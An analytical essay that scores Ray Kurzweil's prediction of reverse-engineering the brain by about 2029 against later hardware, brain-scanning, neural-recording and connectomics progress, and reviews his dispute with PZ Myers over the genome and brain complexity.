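# Kurzweil's prediction that the brain will be reverse-engineered by about 2029

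## What Kurzweil forecast, and the computing estimate behind it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist whose early work included software that recognises printed text and speech. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain during the 2020s, meaning that they would understand its principles of operation well enough to build software that performs the same functions. The forecast is one step in his argument that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with their machines by about 2045, which he calls the Singularity. In 2005 he expected much of the software for human-level machines to come from studying the brain. He is now a researcher at Google with the title "AI Visionary". In September 2026 he also became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to connect brains to computers with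 inhaled nanoparticles (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

Kurzweil bases all of his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, he wrote that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. When one technique reaches its limits, another replaces it. Computing went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. In 2005 he estimated that the power of information technologies doubled about every year, and he expected the doubling time to shrink because cheaper technology attracts more money for research.

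*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Kurzweil's examples look cherry-picked and that plenty of technologies have broken his supposed law. The objection is weak for computing, where price records go back to the 1930s and show a clear trend. But Kurzweil also applied the law to brain scanning and knowledge of the brain, where the records are much shorter.

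### The milestones of 2005

The book contains these dated predictions about the brain and its imitation:

- Supercomputers will have the brain's raw computing power by about 2010, and personal computers will have it by about 2020.
- Within two decades, so by about 2025, scientists will understand in detail how all the regions of the brain work. (Kurzweil counted models of a couple of dozen regions in 2005, out of several hundred.)
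- Effective software models of human intelligence will exist by the mid-2020s.
- A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it will be unable to tell it from a human.
- Uploading, the transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer, will succeed by the end of the 2030s.

Kurzweil's late-2020s date is for functional simulation, not for a copy of anyone's brain. A functional simulation is software that matches what a brain region does without reproducing each neuron and connection. Kurzweil compared this to implants that take over the pancreas's job of regulating insulin. These implants measure blood glucose and release insulin to keep glucose in range, without simulating every islet cell. He thought the same shortcut would work for pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence.

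Uploading is a different and harder task than functional simulation, because a person's memories and character presumably depend on details that such a simulation leaves out. Kurzweil wrote that one could in theory copy a brain without understanding it, but that in practice nobody would know which details to copy, such as whether the exact position of a molecule in a synapse matters or only the overall amount. He thought that only a tested theory of the brain could settle such questions, and the test he had in mind was a functional simulation that passes the Turing test. Any delay in that simulation would therefore delay uploading too. His uploading date also depends on nanobots, robots small enough to scan the brain from inside its capillaries, which he expected by the late 2020s.

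The book does not fully explain how the earlier dates fit together. If software models of human intelligence exist by the mid-2020s, it is not obvious why the Turing test should take until 2029. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil reasoned from the hardware. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. This leads more directly to 2029, though he asserted the decade without deriving it.

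### How the wording changed

Kurzweil has used the year 2029 in his forecasts since the 1990s, but for different events. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test that year. In an interview with WNYC Studios for the radio programme *On the Media*, he said, "By 2029, we'll have finished the reverse engineering of the human brain." This deadline is four years later than in his "within two decades" forecast, but "finished" sets a stricter standard, and by his own count researchers had at that point modelled and tested only 20 regions.

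His talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit caused some confusion about the date. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported for Wired that the job might be only a decade away. When the biologist PZ Myers attacked the forecast, Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades. That fits what he said before and since, so the 2020 date should not count against him. The same report includes a more useful remark from the talk, that the objective was "not necessarily to build a grand simulation" but to understand the brain's principle of operation.

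When O'Keefe (2013) asked in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029". By then he had his own theory that the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain that makes up most of its mass, consists of about 300 million copies of one pattern-recognising module, each with roughly 100 neurons and all running the same algorithm. If he was right, reverse-engineering the brain would be a much smaller task, because scientists would need to decode one module and how the modules connect, instead of a separate method for each region.

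From the 2020s on, Kurzweil has mostly applied the 2029 date to AI. In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected a large language model to pass the Turing test in 2029, provided that such models went beyond what they could do at the time. In the 2024 book, he credited the recent progress to deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on data, and said a key advantage of such networks is that they can "solve problems without understanding them". He did describe deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but he also wrote that the early networks imitated the brain only in a very abstract way, because their inventors devised the method before anyone knew in detail how biological networks are organised. This is nearly the opposite of the 2005 plan, in which the software would follow from an understanding of the brain.

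His expectations for the brain itself now lie mostly beyond 2029. He expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as expecting people to rebuild their bodies and brains by the 2040s and 2050s. His headline dates have not changed. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that he saw no reason to change the 2029 prediction, though AI would probably pass the test sooner. In September 2026 the Hungarian news item *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, from itmania.hu, still gave his dates as 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In remarks that Oreskovic reported from the Subsense event that month, Kurzweil talked about merging the smartphone with the brain.

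Anyone scoring the forecast therefore has to decide which 2029 claim to use. A chatbot that passed a strict Turing test would fulfill the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 and 2024, but it would not show that anyone understands how the hippocampus works.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil measured the computing power of brains and machines in calculations per second (cps). To estimate the brain's figure, he took regions that researchers had already imitated in software, asked how much computing the imitation needed, and scaled up to the whole brain. He did this in three ways.

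The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied the retina. About a fifth of its thickness processes the image instead of capturing it, and this part detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the visual field. Moravec put the output at ten million detections per second. From his experience with robot vision he reckoned that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which gives a billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS, in the unit of the time). The neurons that do this weigh 0.02 grams and the brain is about 75,000 times heavier:

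10⁹ × 75,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Kurzweil based another estimate on the work of Lloyd Watts, who built software models of the auditory system. People locate a sound partly from the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a human does takes 10¹¹ cps. The brain regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and again got 10¹⁴ cps.

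The last estimate used a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a brain region that helps coordinate movement. Researchers at the University of Texas needed about 10⁸ cps to represent the function of 10⁴ neurons, or 10⁴ cps per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, the total is 10¹⁵ cps.

Kurzweil took the agreement among the three estimates as corroboration, then rounded up to 10¹⁶ cps to be conservative. Rounding up does add a margin, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three estimates start from regions that researchers had modeled by 2005, which were presumably among the easier ones. These regions were areas that process sensory input close to the ear and eye, and a structure that repeats the same wiring pattern billions of times. If the parts of the brain that handle language or planning need far more computing per gram, all three estimates would be too low.

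Counting connections gives a similar number, though. In an earlier talk, Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which equals 100 trillion connections at 200 operations per second each. Ganapati reported an estimate by the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha that simulating the brain would require at least 36.8 petaflops (3.7 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory.

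For uploading, Kurzweil used a more expensive version of the connection count. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, so 10¹⁴ connections. A connection needs about five milliseconds to reset and can therefore act some 200 times per second, which makes roughly 10¹⁶ events per second across the brain. Neuron models suggested that each event takes about 1,000 calculations to capture, because the branches of a neuron combine their inputs in complicated ways. The result:

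10¹⁴ connections × 200 per second × 1,000 calculations ≈ 10¹⁹ cps.

The memory estimates differ even more. He estimated 10¹³ bits for functional simulation, assuming that a person knows about ten million "chunks" (a face, a chess position, the meaning of a word) and that each takes a million bits. His estimate for uploading was 10¹⁸ bits, allowing 10⁴ bits for each of the 10¹⁴ connections.

Later work is fairly consistent with Kurzweil's lower computing figure. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the literature and talked to neuroscientists for the report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ falls within that range, but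 so do numbers a thousand times higher. His uploading figure looks more optimistic. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the requirement at about 10¹⁸ if a copy needs only the pattern of neural firing, about 10²² if it must also reproduce the electrical behaviour of each neuron's compartments, and higher still if the chemistry matters. Nobody yet knows which level of detail is sufficient.

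Kurzweil argued that this sort of uncertainty hardly matters. If his estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity would slip by only about eight years. A factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21. A thousandfold improvement is ten doublings, which go quickly when each takes less than a year. The second and third factors of a thousand add less time than the first because he expected the doublings to speed up. This is correct as a point about exponential growth, but it depends heavily on the doubling time. It also covers only errors in the amount of computing, so it doesn't apply if the software turns out to be the hard part.

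### What the hardware did

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was fairly accurate. He wrote in one place that supercomputers would match the brain by the end of the decade, and in another that they would reach 10¹⁶ cps early in the next one. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in November 2011, when it reached 10.5 petaflops on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines. In June 2013, China's Tianhe-2 exceeded Modha's higher processing requirement, with a theoretical peak of about 55 petaflops, though it had less than half the memory he had specified. By November 2024 the leading machine, El Capitan in California, ran at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than a hundred times Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

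Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers was wrong. How far off it was depends on the numerical precision of a "calculation", which he did not specify. The TOP500 supercomputer ranking counts arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. Graphics cards, which offer the most computing for the money, are built for shorter numbers, and modern AI software can use numbers as short as four bits.

| | Price at launch | 32-bit operations per second | 4-bit operations per second, best case |
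|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3080 (2020) | $699 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 (2025) | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |

(The best case counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The prices are for the card alone, without the computer around it.)

In 2020, the target year, $1,000 bought between a seventh and less than a two-hundredth of 10¹⁶ cps. In 2025, the 4-bit figure was still more than five times too low, and the 32-bit figure was about 180 times too low. At the 64-bit precision used in the supercomputer ranking, the 2025 card's figure is less than 10¹², more than ten thousand times too low. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow these gaps by a factor of only about 1.6.

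Kurzweil's own later figures also show slower growth than he forecast in 2005. The price chart in his 2024 book ends in 2023 at a little over 10¹¹ computations per second (cps) per dollar, or about 10¹⁴ for $1,000. He also wrote there that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. These figures are consistent, since 11,200 is between 13 and 14 doublings, which take about 18 years at that rate. The 2005 forecast required a doubling about every ten months, because personal computers then ran at a little over 10⁹ cps and Kurzweil's chart had them reaching 10¹⁶ by 2025, which is 23 doublings in 20 years. He moved the date up to 2020 by counting on special-purpose chips and the idle capacity of other people's computers. Special-purpose chips did arrive, as graphics and AI processors, but the 2024 book's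 figures already include them.

The doubling time therefore grew longer than the one year he had assumed in 2005, although he had predicted it would get shorter. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 should buy 10¹⁶ cps in the early 2030s, more than a decade later than he forecast. Underestimating the brain's computing power would also cause longer delays at this rate. A thousandfold underestimate would delay his forecast by about 13 years instead of eight, and a billionfold one by about 40 instead of 21.

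One comparison in Kurzweil's 2024 book overstates hardware progress. Kurzweil credited a single Google Cloud A3 virtual machine with 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023, which would be enough for his uploading estimate, but Google advertised that figure for an entire cluster of tens of thousands of chips. One A3 virtual machine has eight chips, which together perform a little under 10¹⁶ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is still roughly the brain's capacity by his estimate, so a machine of that capacity was available as a standard product in 2023 for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

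Kurzweil's miss on price probably matters little for reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. A neuroscience laboratory doesn't need brain-scale computing on a $1,000 desktop, and large institutions have had access to 10¹⁶ cps since 2011. If the estimate is anywhere near right, researchers have had enough raw computing for a functional simulation for about fifteen years, but they haven't known what to run on it.

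Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructed his case for the software in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He argued that brain scanning and databases of brain data were doubling about once a year, and that working models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil claimed the software would develop fast but never measured its progress in years or compared it with the hardware's, so it was unclear whether the software would arrive in time.

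## The brain-scanning trend and how it turned out

Kurzweil expected the missing software to come from brain scans. In an interview about his 2005 book, he told Computerworld that "five or six new scanning technologies" let people watch, for the first time, the brain create thoughts.

The resolution a brain scan needs depends on what it is meant to show. The cell body of a neuron is roughly 10 to 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, so a scanner that resolves a few micrometres can locate neurons. Seeing how they connect is much harder, because the thinnest branches leading to synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other, are only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. In the images from which researchers trace wiring, each pixel covers about 10 nanometres, as the physician Max Schons explained in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Recording activity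 is a separate problem, because a neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a millisecond and occurs only in a living brain.

No instrument in 2005 came close to doing all of this. Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen from outside the skull, resolved one to three millimetres and took a few seconds per image. Magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons, could time activity to the millisecond but locate it only to within about a centimetre. Destructive scanning was far sharper. Andreas Nowatzyk at Carnegie Mellon was scanning a mouse's nervous system at under 200 nanometres, and a machine at Texas A&M could slice and image a whole mouse brain at 250 nanometres in a month. Kurzweil thought 200 nanometres was approaching the resolution needed for full reverse-engineering. That was optimistic. Pixels of 10 nanometres are 20 times finer in each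 direction, so the same tissue needs 8,000 times as many.

Kurzweil thought the brain could be reverse-engineered without a complete map. A region may have billions of neurons but only a limited number of types, so he wrote that researchers need to scan only enough of its connections to understand the basic pattern.

### The twelve-month doubling

Kurzweil's main claim about the trend was that the resolution of noninvasive scanners doubled about every twelve months "per unit volume". Doubling the number of distinguishable points in a given volume makes the image only about 26 percent sharper along each dimension, so halving the smallest visible distance takes three doublings, or about three years.

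The following calculation is not Kurzweil's, but it uses his rate. Start from 1 millimetre in 2005 and allow 24 doublings by 2029:

2²⁴ ≈ 17 million times finer by volume, which is 2⁸ = 256 times finer in each dimension

1 millimetre ÷ 256 ≈ 4 micrometres

A scanner like that would show cell bodies but not synapses. Reaching a resolution of 10 nanometres would require a 100,000-fold improvement in each dimension, or 10¹⁵ by volume. That is about 50 doublings, so even if the trend had held, noninvasive scanning would not have shown the wiring until the mid-2050s, decades after Kurzweil's predicted date of about 2029.

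The trend, which called for a resolution of about 8 micrometres by 2026, did not hold. According to *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI*, published in June 2026, structural MRI of a whole living brain can reach half a millimetre at best within 15 minutes, and 1 millimetre is still the most typical resolution. Experimental machines do somewhat better. *In vivo imaging of the human brain* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) presented images from Iseult, a French scanner with a field of 11.7 tesla, about four times as strong as that of a good hospital machine. *Design of an 8‐Channel Transmit 32‐Channel Receive 11.7T Head Coil*, also from June 2026, includes a 25-minute scan of one volunteer at the same field strength, with a resolution of 0.2 millimetres.

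Going from 1 millimetre to 0.2 is a 125-fold improvement by volume, or about seven doublings in 21 years. That is one doubling every three years for the best experimental result, and one every seven years for the half-millimetre scans. Resolution is hard to improve partly because the signal from each point shrinks with its volume. Halving the width of a point cuts its signal to an eighth. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the scanning time, so making up the loss takes 64 times as long. Stronger magnets recover some of the lost signal.

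These are also pictures of anatomy, such as the very fine veins in the 0.2-millimetre scan. In September 2026, when Obriot, Amor and colleagues published *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, researchers were still testing whether the method for measuring brain activity at 11.7 tesla was stable and reliable. Sharper fMRI would still measure blood oxygen, which, as Kurzweil pointed out, follows neural activity only indirectly and with a delay.

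### Nanobots

Kurzweil thought the most powerful approach would be to scan the brain from inside. He expected robots no bigger than a blood cell (seven to eight micrometres). Billions of them would travel through the capillaries, record nearby neurons, and send the results wirelessly to one another and to computers that would assemble the scan.

Capillaries reach almost every part of the brain. Kurzweil wrote that nearly all neurons lie within two or three cell-widths of one, so a nanobot would need a range of only about 50 micrometres. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), an analysis of the physical limits on recording every neuron in a mouse brain, gives a typical capillary spacing of 73 micrometres, which is consistent with his claim. But it puts the narrowest capillaries at three to four micrometres. Red blood cells bend to squeeze through these, but a rigid robot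 of the same size would get stuck, and blocking a significant fraction of the capillaries could cause a stroke.

The capillary walls are the other obstacle. Their cells sit so close together that little except oxygen, glucose and certain other small molecules can leave the blood, an arrangement known as the blood-brain barrier. Kurzweil proposed several ways past it:

- A nanobot of 20 nanometres or less could slip through. He thought this the least practical option, since so small a device could do very little.
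- A larger one could stay in the blood and push an arm through the wall. The arm would be under 20 nanometres wide and reach up to 50 micrometres.
- It could stay in the capillary and look through the wall with a miniature optical scanner. Kurzweil had in mind a camera at the University of Pennsylvania that could image about 100 cells at a depth of 10 micrometres, with 150 micrometres planned.
- Some nanobots could send signals into the tissue while others picked them up, and computers would work out the structure in between.
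- A nanobot could break through the wall and repair the damage behind it, an idea from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas.
- Doctors could open the barrier for a while with a substance such as the sugar mannitol, or avoid the bloodstream by injecting nanobots directly into the brain.

Mannitol already worked in 2005, but most of the methods on the list are ways to get a robot to the neurons once a working robot exists. The arm, for instance, would be 2,500 times as long as it was wide. Kurzweil based his forecast for the robot itself on the general trend towards smaller and cheaper devices, and he noted that four major conferences already dealt with blood-cell-sized machines. From this he "conservatively" expected the technology during the 2020s.

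As of December 2026, nobody has built such a robot. Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil now advises, is working on something much simpler. Users would inhale nanoparticles, and magnetic coils in a cap would control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Kurzweil's nanobots were supposed to carry their own sensors, computers and radios, whereas Subsense's particles would rely mostly on the cap. *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle-Based Wireless Brain-Computer Interface* (Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes related particles that convert an external magnetic field into an electric field next to the neurons.

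Subsense is also at an early stage. Oreskovic reported in September that the company had raised $27 million, was running experiments on mice and had a non-functional mock-up of the cap. Nothing in his account suggests that the product could map synapses.

### Recording neurons as they fire

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording tracked how many neurons researchers had recorded at once since the 1950s. The number had doubled about every seven years, far slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for brain data.

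Growth has sped up since then, mainly because of calcium imaging. Researchers engineer an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium flows in, which happens when a neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. In *State of Brain Emulation*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reported that since 2008 calcium imaging had gone from recording a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex, and electrodes from a few hundred to several thousand. Taking both the number of neurons and the sampling rate into account, they estimated that recordings carried about 100 times as much data per second, which is a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 130,000.

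The million-neuron recording also captured only two images per second, while neurons can fire dozens of times per second. Schons estimates that a full recording of a mouse brain would sample 70 million neurons 200 times per second, or 14 billion measurements per second. The million-neuron recording made two million per second, about 7,000 times fewer. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but from far fewer cells. In human patients, surgeons have used high-density probes during operations to record up to about 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes.

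Nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously. Researchers have come closest in the larval zebrafish, which is easier to image because it is tiny and transparent. They recorded around 80 percent of its neurons, at about one image per second. In a mouse, brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

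Heat is a further limit. The usual method for imaging deep tissue excites the glowing proteins with very short laser pulses. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* assumes one pulse of 0.1 nanojoules per neuron per image, 1,000 images per second and (rounding up) 10⁸ neurons:

10⁸ × 1,000 per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

This would overheat a mouse's brain, which can safely get rid of only tens of milliwatts of extra heat. Much brighter markers could bring the power down to about 100 milliwatts, and neurons that made their own light would need no laser. Wires might also work. In the same analysis, even 7.5 million electrodes would take up less than 1 percent of the brain's volume if each wire were about 400 nanometres thick. Another option in the analysis is to thread flexible nanowires through the capillaries, the route Kurzweil proposed for his robots. Nobody has done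 any of this at the scale of a whole mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

### Maps of the wiring

Destructive scanning has made the most progress. To map a piece of brain, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images. People have to correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one, in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

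A large consortium finished the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain in 2024. The same year, researchers from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The fragment is less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains 57,000 cells, about 16,000 of them neurons, and the data fill 1,400 terabytes, according to Cosmos' *Largest fragment of the human brain mapped*.

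The 2025 mouse map, from a consortium called MICrONS, is the most ambitious of these because it combines wiring with activity. While a mouse watched short video clips, the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex (Princeton University, 2025). They then sliced and imaged the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the consortium's paper, notes that in 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, used the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons as his example of an impossible request. MICrONS came close, but it recorded only some of the neurons, and by January 2025 people had proofread the axons (output fibres) of only about 1,700.

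In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

| | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, brain (2024) | under 0.1 mm³ | 140,000 | about 50 million | yes |
| Human cortex, fragment (2024) | about 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells |
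| Mouse visual cortex, fragment (2025) | 0.9 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | small part |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | under 0.1 mm³ (brain only) | 166,000 | 125 million | yes |

(The projects used different software to detect synapses, so the two fly counts are not directly comparable.)

The record for volume has barely moved since 2024. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, from February 2026, still puts the upper limit for images that show synapses at about one cubic millimetre. Two American projects are each working to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2 to 3 percent of the whole, and Januszewski and Jain report that a proofread map of an entire zebrafish larva's brain is coming.

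Scanning has become much faster at the coarser resolution that impressed Kurzweil. The Texas A&M machine needed a month to scan a mouse brain, while a newer microscope that Zanichelli and colleagues describe takes 24 hours per colour channel at a broadly similar resolution. Speed has therefore increased about thirtyfold in two decades, or five doublings. This resolution is useful for following long nerve fibres across the brain but is still far too coarse for tracing dense wiring.

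### What a whole brain would cost

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 study by the British research foundation Wellcome, recommends a complete map of the mouse brain as a goal for the following 10 to 15 years. It estimates that proofreading alone might take 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons gives the study's cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

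He now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he says a first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Much of the reduction comes from PATHFINDER, a Google program that he says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower the proofreading cost in Wellcome's estimate to roughly $90–260 million. Expansion microscopy could also save money. Researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells it up to 20 times in each direction, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio combines this with protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinguishable colours, so that software can trace them more easily. E11 Bio (2024) expects its method to make whole-brain maps at least 100 times cheaper.

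These numbers are forecasts, and E11 Bio is assessing its own product. Its demonstration covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or one part in 45,000 of the whole. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, still describe proofreading as the dominant cost. Schons himself estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron today. A budget of $100 million for a whole mouse brain would allow about $1.40 per neuron for all the work, including proofreading.

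Electron microscopes could also do the imaging if enough of them ran at once. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 40 to 50 of the fastest models would need five years to image a mouse brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* discusses facilities with hundreds of microscopes, which would probably cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The US National Institutes of Health started a smaller programme in 2023 with $150 million. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

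Kurzweil's plan to sample each region would not require a complete map of the human brain. But one cubic millimetre from each of the several hundred regions he counted adds up to about the volume of a mouse brain, so the samples would probably cost about as much to map as a mouse brain. Even on Schons's five-year schedule, a project that started now would finish after 2029. The samples would also cut off most of the long fibres that connect regions.

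Schons estimates the cost of mapping a complete human brain by multiplying the mouse figures by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after that. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres, at least 2,000 times as much as for a mouse. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE wants to X-ray a whole human brain at 0.3 micrometres. At the speed it has reached, one cubic millimetre per minute, the scan would take a little over two years, but it would not show synapses. Schons gives no separate date for a human connectome, but a human brain emulation would need one. His optimistic date for the first emulation is the late 2040s, and he allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years.

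## The dispute over how complex the brain is

Even a perfect scan of the brain would only provide data. Kurzweil's forecast also depends on researchers turning that data into working models, which he expected to follow soon after. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* (2001), he estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of processors. At that rate, programmers in 2029 would be only about 25 times as productive as in 2001. Kurzweil still thought they could write human-level software because they could study a working example, the brain.

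Kurzweil could point to some early successes. He described a conversation with Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT who had doubted that AI could learn anything from the brain (Kurzweil 2007). Poggio told him that new findings about the early stages of the visual cortex had greatly improved his computer simulations, although Poggio didn't understand why at first. This is one anecdote about an unusually well-studied region, so it is weak evidence about the several hundred others.

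Kurzweil's more general reason for expecting quick progress was that a brain region may be simpler to describe than the neurons in it. In his pancreas example, the chemistry of a single islet cell is complicated, but glucose regulation follows only a few rules. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil made the same point about electronics, where the physics of one transistor requires complicated equations but a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers needs only a few formulas. A circuit designer can use the multiplier without thinking about the transistors.

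These examples show that a system with complicated parts can have a short description, but not that the description is easy to find. Engineers knew what a multiplier was for before they built one, and physiologists knew that the pancreas regulates glucose long before anyone could imitate it. For most brain regions, though, nobody can yet state the function precisely enough to check whether a replacement performs it.

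### The genome argument

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, and each can take one of four forms, which is two bits of information:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly 800 million bytes

Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that it could be compressed to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He used 50 million in his 2010 talk. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

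Kurzweil's compressed figure of 50 million bytes is too low if he meant it literally. The best lossless compression programs need about 1.6 bits per base pair, so the whole genome takes around 600 million bytes. But 50 million is reasonable as an estimate of the part that matters. Comparing the DNA of different mammals, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8 percent of the human genome, which is about 60 million bytes. Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend much on the exact number, since even 800 million bytes is manageable.

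In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), Myers attacked the argument. He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's compressed code. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to change the activity of one protein at a time and measure the effect on others.

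Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He was using the genome only to estimate how complex the brain's design is, in answer to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. The RHEB example therefore fails, because it is an objection to a method he did not suggest. Myers also predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. He was right, but the prediction is less relevant for the same reason. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, could predict the shapes of many proteins by then, but a protein's shape does not fully explain what it does.

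In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers argued that the size of a seed puts no upper limit on the complexity of the process it starts. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't reveal how much information it takes to create the operating systems and games that run on it.

Kurzweil has the stronger argument on the narrow point about information. If a process follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, the starting information, the rules and the number of steps completely describe the result, so it has a short description even if it looks far more complicated. Myers pointed out that chance events during development make every neuron different, but evolution can't have designed those differences. The games and operating systems in Myers's comparison come from outside the chip, so they correspond to what a brain learns, which Kurzweil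 never said the genome contained.

The recipe is short only for a living cell, which doesn't need instructions for how proteins fold, drift and stick to each other because chemistry determines that. Programmers who wanted to grow a brain in software from the same 25 million bytes would have to simulate the chemistry. If they study the finished brain instead, as Kurzweil proposed, the shortness of the recipe may not help them. A modern cipher takes only a few hundred lines of code, but its output looks random and nobody has a practical way to work back from it to the key. Brains are presumably easier to study than ciphers, but the genome argument gives no estimate of how much easier.

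The neurologist Steven Novella raised a different problem in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Kurzweil had written that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella answered that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, depth perception needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. The design Kurzweil described therefore depends partly on experience.

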